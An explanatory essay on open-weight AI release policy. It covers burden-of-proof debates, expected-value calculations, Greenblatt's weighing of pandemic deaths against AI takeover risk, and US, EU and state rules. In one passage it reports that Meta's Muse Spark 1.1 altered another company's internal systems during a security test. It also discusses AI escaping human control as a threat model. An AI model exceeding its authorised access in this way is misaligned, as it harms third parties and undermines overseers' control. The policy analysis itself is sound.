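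Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he doesn't want a ban on open-weight models. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks other open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because their use is hard to monitor and they are impossible to withdraw. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He writes that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

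The statement doesn't specify what result would be good enough, which is the hardest part. A law that only required developers to run tests would block no releases, while one that required them to show low risk after someone had removed the safeguards might block every leading open-weight model. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), calling Anthropic's position ambiguous since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

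Anthropic has also argued against a restriction on its own models. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of them, and the company switched both off worldwide. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models offered the same capability, and compares this with the argument in the industry letter. The comparison is fair, since in both cases companies argued that a restriction would remove little risk. But Anthropic could switch its models off because they were closed, an option Z.ai does not have for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

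Brooks would accept a rule requiring leading developers to get outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision before a release. Amodei also wants mandatory tests. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would allow the release, while Özcan and colleagues would hold it back.

### Why so little proof exists

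Closed developers seldom share the helpful-only models that outsiders would need to measure what safety training does. There is good reason not to release these models widely, but developers could still lend them to a few vetted laboratories. Outsiders can instead remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but this may change the model in other ways, and the most capable models are closed.

Testers also withhold results that could help an attacker. An attacker could use a detailed account of where a model succeeds at weapons-related work to decide which model to use and for what. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a June 2026 US executive order goes further by classifying both the process for testing advanced cyber abilities and the threshold at which a model is covered. This secrecy may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking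 whether the threshold is too strict or too loose.

Commercial interests affect what companies publish. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng accusing companies that would rather not compete with open source of exaggerating AI's dangers to win licensing rules. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but a closed developer gains from publishing evidence that a rival's open model is dangerous, and would lose from publishing evidence that its own models' refusals achieve little. An open developer has the opposite incentives.

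Independent testers often start too late to inform the decision. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. The result was useful to defenders and to anyone considering later models, but it could not affect that release.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 5 units of benefit, that a disaster would cost 100 units, and that p is the chance that the release causes one. Then

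value of release = 5 − 100p

which is zero when p = 5 / 100, or 5%. At a 2% chance of disaster, the release is worth 3 units. At 10%, it loses 5. Two people can therefore agree about the benefits and about how bad a disaster would be, and still reach opposite conclusions because one believes 2% and the other 10%.

One way to find out who is right would be to watch what happens after many similar releases. Each one that passes without a disaster favours the lower estimate, but only slightly. After n of them, the odds on 2% rather than 10% have been multiplied by

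(0.98 / 0.90)^n

Ten clean releases multiply the odds in favor of the lower figure by 2.3, so someone who began with no preference would be 70% confident in it. Multiplying the odds by ten takes about 27 clean releases. Learning this way is dangerous, because even if the true chance of disaster is only 2% per release, there is a 42% chance of at least one disaster in 27 releases. Real releases also differ too much to be counted equally. Many of the 37 model families in RAND's review were too weak to cause a disaster, so their clean record is weak evidence about the next powerful model.

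Experiments are safer, but they measure something like how much a model helps novices rather than p, so somebody then has to work out what the result means for the chance of a disaster. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI could plausibly have multiplied novices' success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. If the chance of a disaster without the release is 7%, and the release would multiply it by the same factor as AI multiplied success in the trial, a factor of 1.3 would add about 2 percentage points and a factor of 2.4 about 10, and both factors are within the trial's range.

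The 7% chance of disaster without the release is an invented figure, and it matters as much as the trial result. If the chance is actually 0.7%, even multiplying it by 2.62 adds only about 1.1 percentage points, and the release is well worth it. A trial of novices can't measure this chance, because it depends on how many people want to cause a disaster and how competent they are.

Studies can still settle easy cases. If skilled testers have tried hard to make a model dangerous and it still can't do any important part of the work, 10% is not credible. Tests are least helpful when a model has some dangerous ability and nobody knows how often people would use that ability successfully.

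### When waiting is worth it

A developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't take back published weights, so waiting is more attractive than the break-even figure suggests. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that p is 2% and a 30% chance that it is 10%. The average is 4.4%, just below the break-even point, so releasing now is worth 0.6 units. But if a study could reveal the true figure, the developer could wait for the result and publish only if p was 2%, which is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units.

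If the study gives the right answer only a fraction a of the time, and the developer follows it, waiting is worth

0.7 × a × 3 − 0.3 × (1 − a) × 5

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release now | 0.6 |
| Wait for a study that is right 60% of the time | 0.66 |
| Wait for a study that is right 90% of the time | 1.74 |
| Wait for a study that is always right | 2.1 |

These figures leave out the benefits lost by waiting. If the study would be perfect, the developer should wait for it unless the delay would lose more than about 43% of the release's benefits. If the study would be right 60% of the time, waiting is a mistake even if the delay would lose just over 2% of them. Waiting for more evidence therefore makes sense only if the developer can expect useful evidence to arrive.

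The time available to gather evidence and act on it depends partly on the capability lag between closed and open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, calls this lag the "policymaking runway", because officials can study an ability in closed models before it appears in open ones. AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber abilities, down from 6 to 10. If a good trial takes six months to run and analyse, and a government needs another three to act on it, the process would fit within a ten-month lag but not a four-month one.

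A short lag also reduces what one developer can achieve by waiting, because a rival may soon publish an equally capable model. The benefits and added risk of releasing first both shrink, so the break-even chance stays roughly the same, but getting the decision right matters less.

A four-month delay may still be valuable if defenders can use it. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time. Amodei worries that biology is different, because defending people against a new virus takes years even in the best case. If so, a short delay would give much less protection against biological attacks than against cyberattacks.

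### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, tried to fill in such a calculation with real estimates. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. COVID killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt guessed that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. Multiplying the two gives

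0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000

expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's own figure is higher, perhaps 100,000, presumably to allow for the "somewhat more" and for even deadlier pandemics. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that the benefits of release probably outweighed the deaths. Open weights let safety researchers outside the big companies modify powerful models and look inside them, and also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought both would reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control and taking over, which he put at about 30%. He estimated expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

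The result depends largely on that last figure. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so each year of open release would have to reduce those deaths by only 1 part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths from pandemics. Someone who expected 8 million deaths from these larger risks would need a reduction of 1 part in 80, and it is much harder to believe that some extra research would achieve that. Two people could therefore agree about biological weapons and still disagree about open weights because they disagree about AI takeover.

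Greenblatt didn't think this justified campaigning for such releases, which would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. But he also advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them. He expected to oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could survive and spread on their own.

The benefit to research is the weakest part of the calculation. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which developers can publish without releasing their best models. Greenblatt himself wrote that the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. If that is right, companies could provide most of the benefit with a tiny fraction of the deaths.

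### Alexander's case for letting something go wrong first

Scott Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable in the long run but doesn't want to fight them now. He argues that the public "hates preparing for impending threats" and reacts strongly once something bad has happened. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers that would give no warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. He doesn't count misuse of open models among these dangers, because he expects that if criminals used them to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

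Alexander extends this to biological weapons. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects even a small AI-assisted attack to cause a panic and a ban. He also thinks that users who own their AI are freer than those who rent it, so supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

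Alexander names the best objection himself. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. If attempts happen at random at a rate of r per year, and t is the number of years between a modest improvement and a catastrophic one, the chance of no attempt in between is

e^(−rt)

With one attempt every two years and a gap of one year, the chance of no attempt during the gap is 61%, so there would probably be no warning. Alexander replies that AI will also make attempts more frequent. At two a year, the chance falls to 14%. Nobody knows either rate, and an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators can tell that AI was involved.

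A plan to ban open releases after the first serious attack could stop the next model from being released, but attackers would keep the ones they had already downloaded. The plan works only if society can live indefinitely with the most dangerous model that is public when the ban comes.

### What governments ask for

The clearest official statement on the burden of proof came in July 2024, when NTIA advised the US government on open weights. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little evidence to rule them out permanently. According to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the advice was to monitor for risks without restricting the models then available. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes an earlier review in which researchers reached a similar view, finding "very little evidence" that open language models could help bad actors more than closed ones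 or ordinary tools.

NTIA in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, but it also told the government to look for the evidence. It recommended choosing warning signs for each risk, setting thresholds in advance, and considering action once a threshold was crossed. One of its reasons for not banning releases was that a ban would prevent people from learning what the models do. That was a sensible reason for the models of 2024, but it is a poor one for publishing a model that may be catastrophic, since people can also learn a good deal by testing it before release.

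The US government seeks more evidence about closed models than about open ones in the review it began in 2026. The White House had not published its voluntary framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the details come from anonymous sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government gets 30 days to review a covered closed model before release, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026) writes in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

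This seems backwards, because a company can correct a mistake with a closed model more easily than with an open one. A partial defence is that the best closed models reach new abilities first, so reviewing them gives the government early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But the warning is only useful if someone acts on it in the following months, and the framework apparently gives nobody the job of checking the open model when it is released.

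*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example of the problem. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, which would apparently escape review just because its weights were open. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, wants the government to review both open and closed models and ban those that fail.

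MacCarthy answers two common objections. The first is that testing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. This isn't very convincing, since a closed model's host can watch for such attempts and stop them. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The second objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and US law can regulate both. Enforcing a ban there would probably stop casual users but not a foreign government or a determined criminal. MacCarthy and Amodei both accept that effective controls would need China's cooperation.

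The EU asks more of developers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses one. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they fall into this class. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards and documentation before release. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. That could stop a company from selling a dangerous open model in Europe, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

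California and New York mainly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. As described, neither law requires developers to prove that a release is safe. The reporting rules will produce less evidence about open models than about closed ones, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

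Limiting a law to large companies spares start-ups a heavy burden, but a small company can also publish a dangerous model. The federal law proposed by Anthropic (2026) would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A smaller developer would be exempt even if its model were just as dangerous, which doesn't fit well with Amodei's call to test every sufficiently capable model. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. Such a threshold would fit the risk better, but the government would have to test a model, or trust the developer's tests, before it knew whether the law applied.
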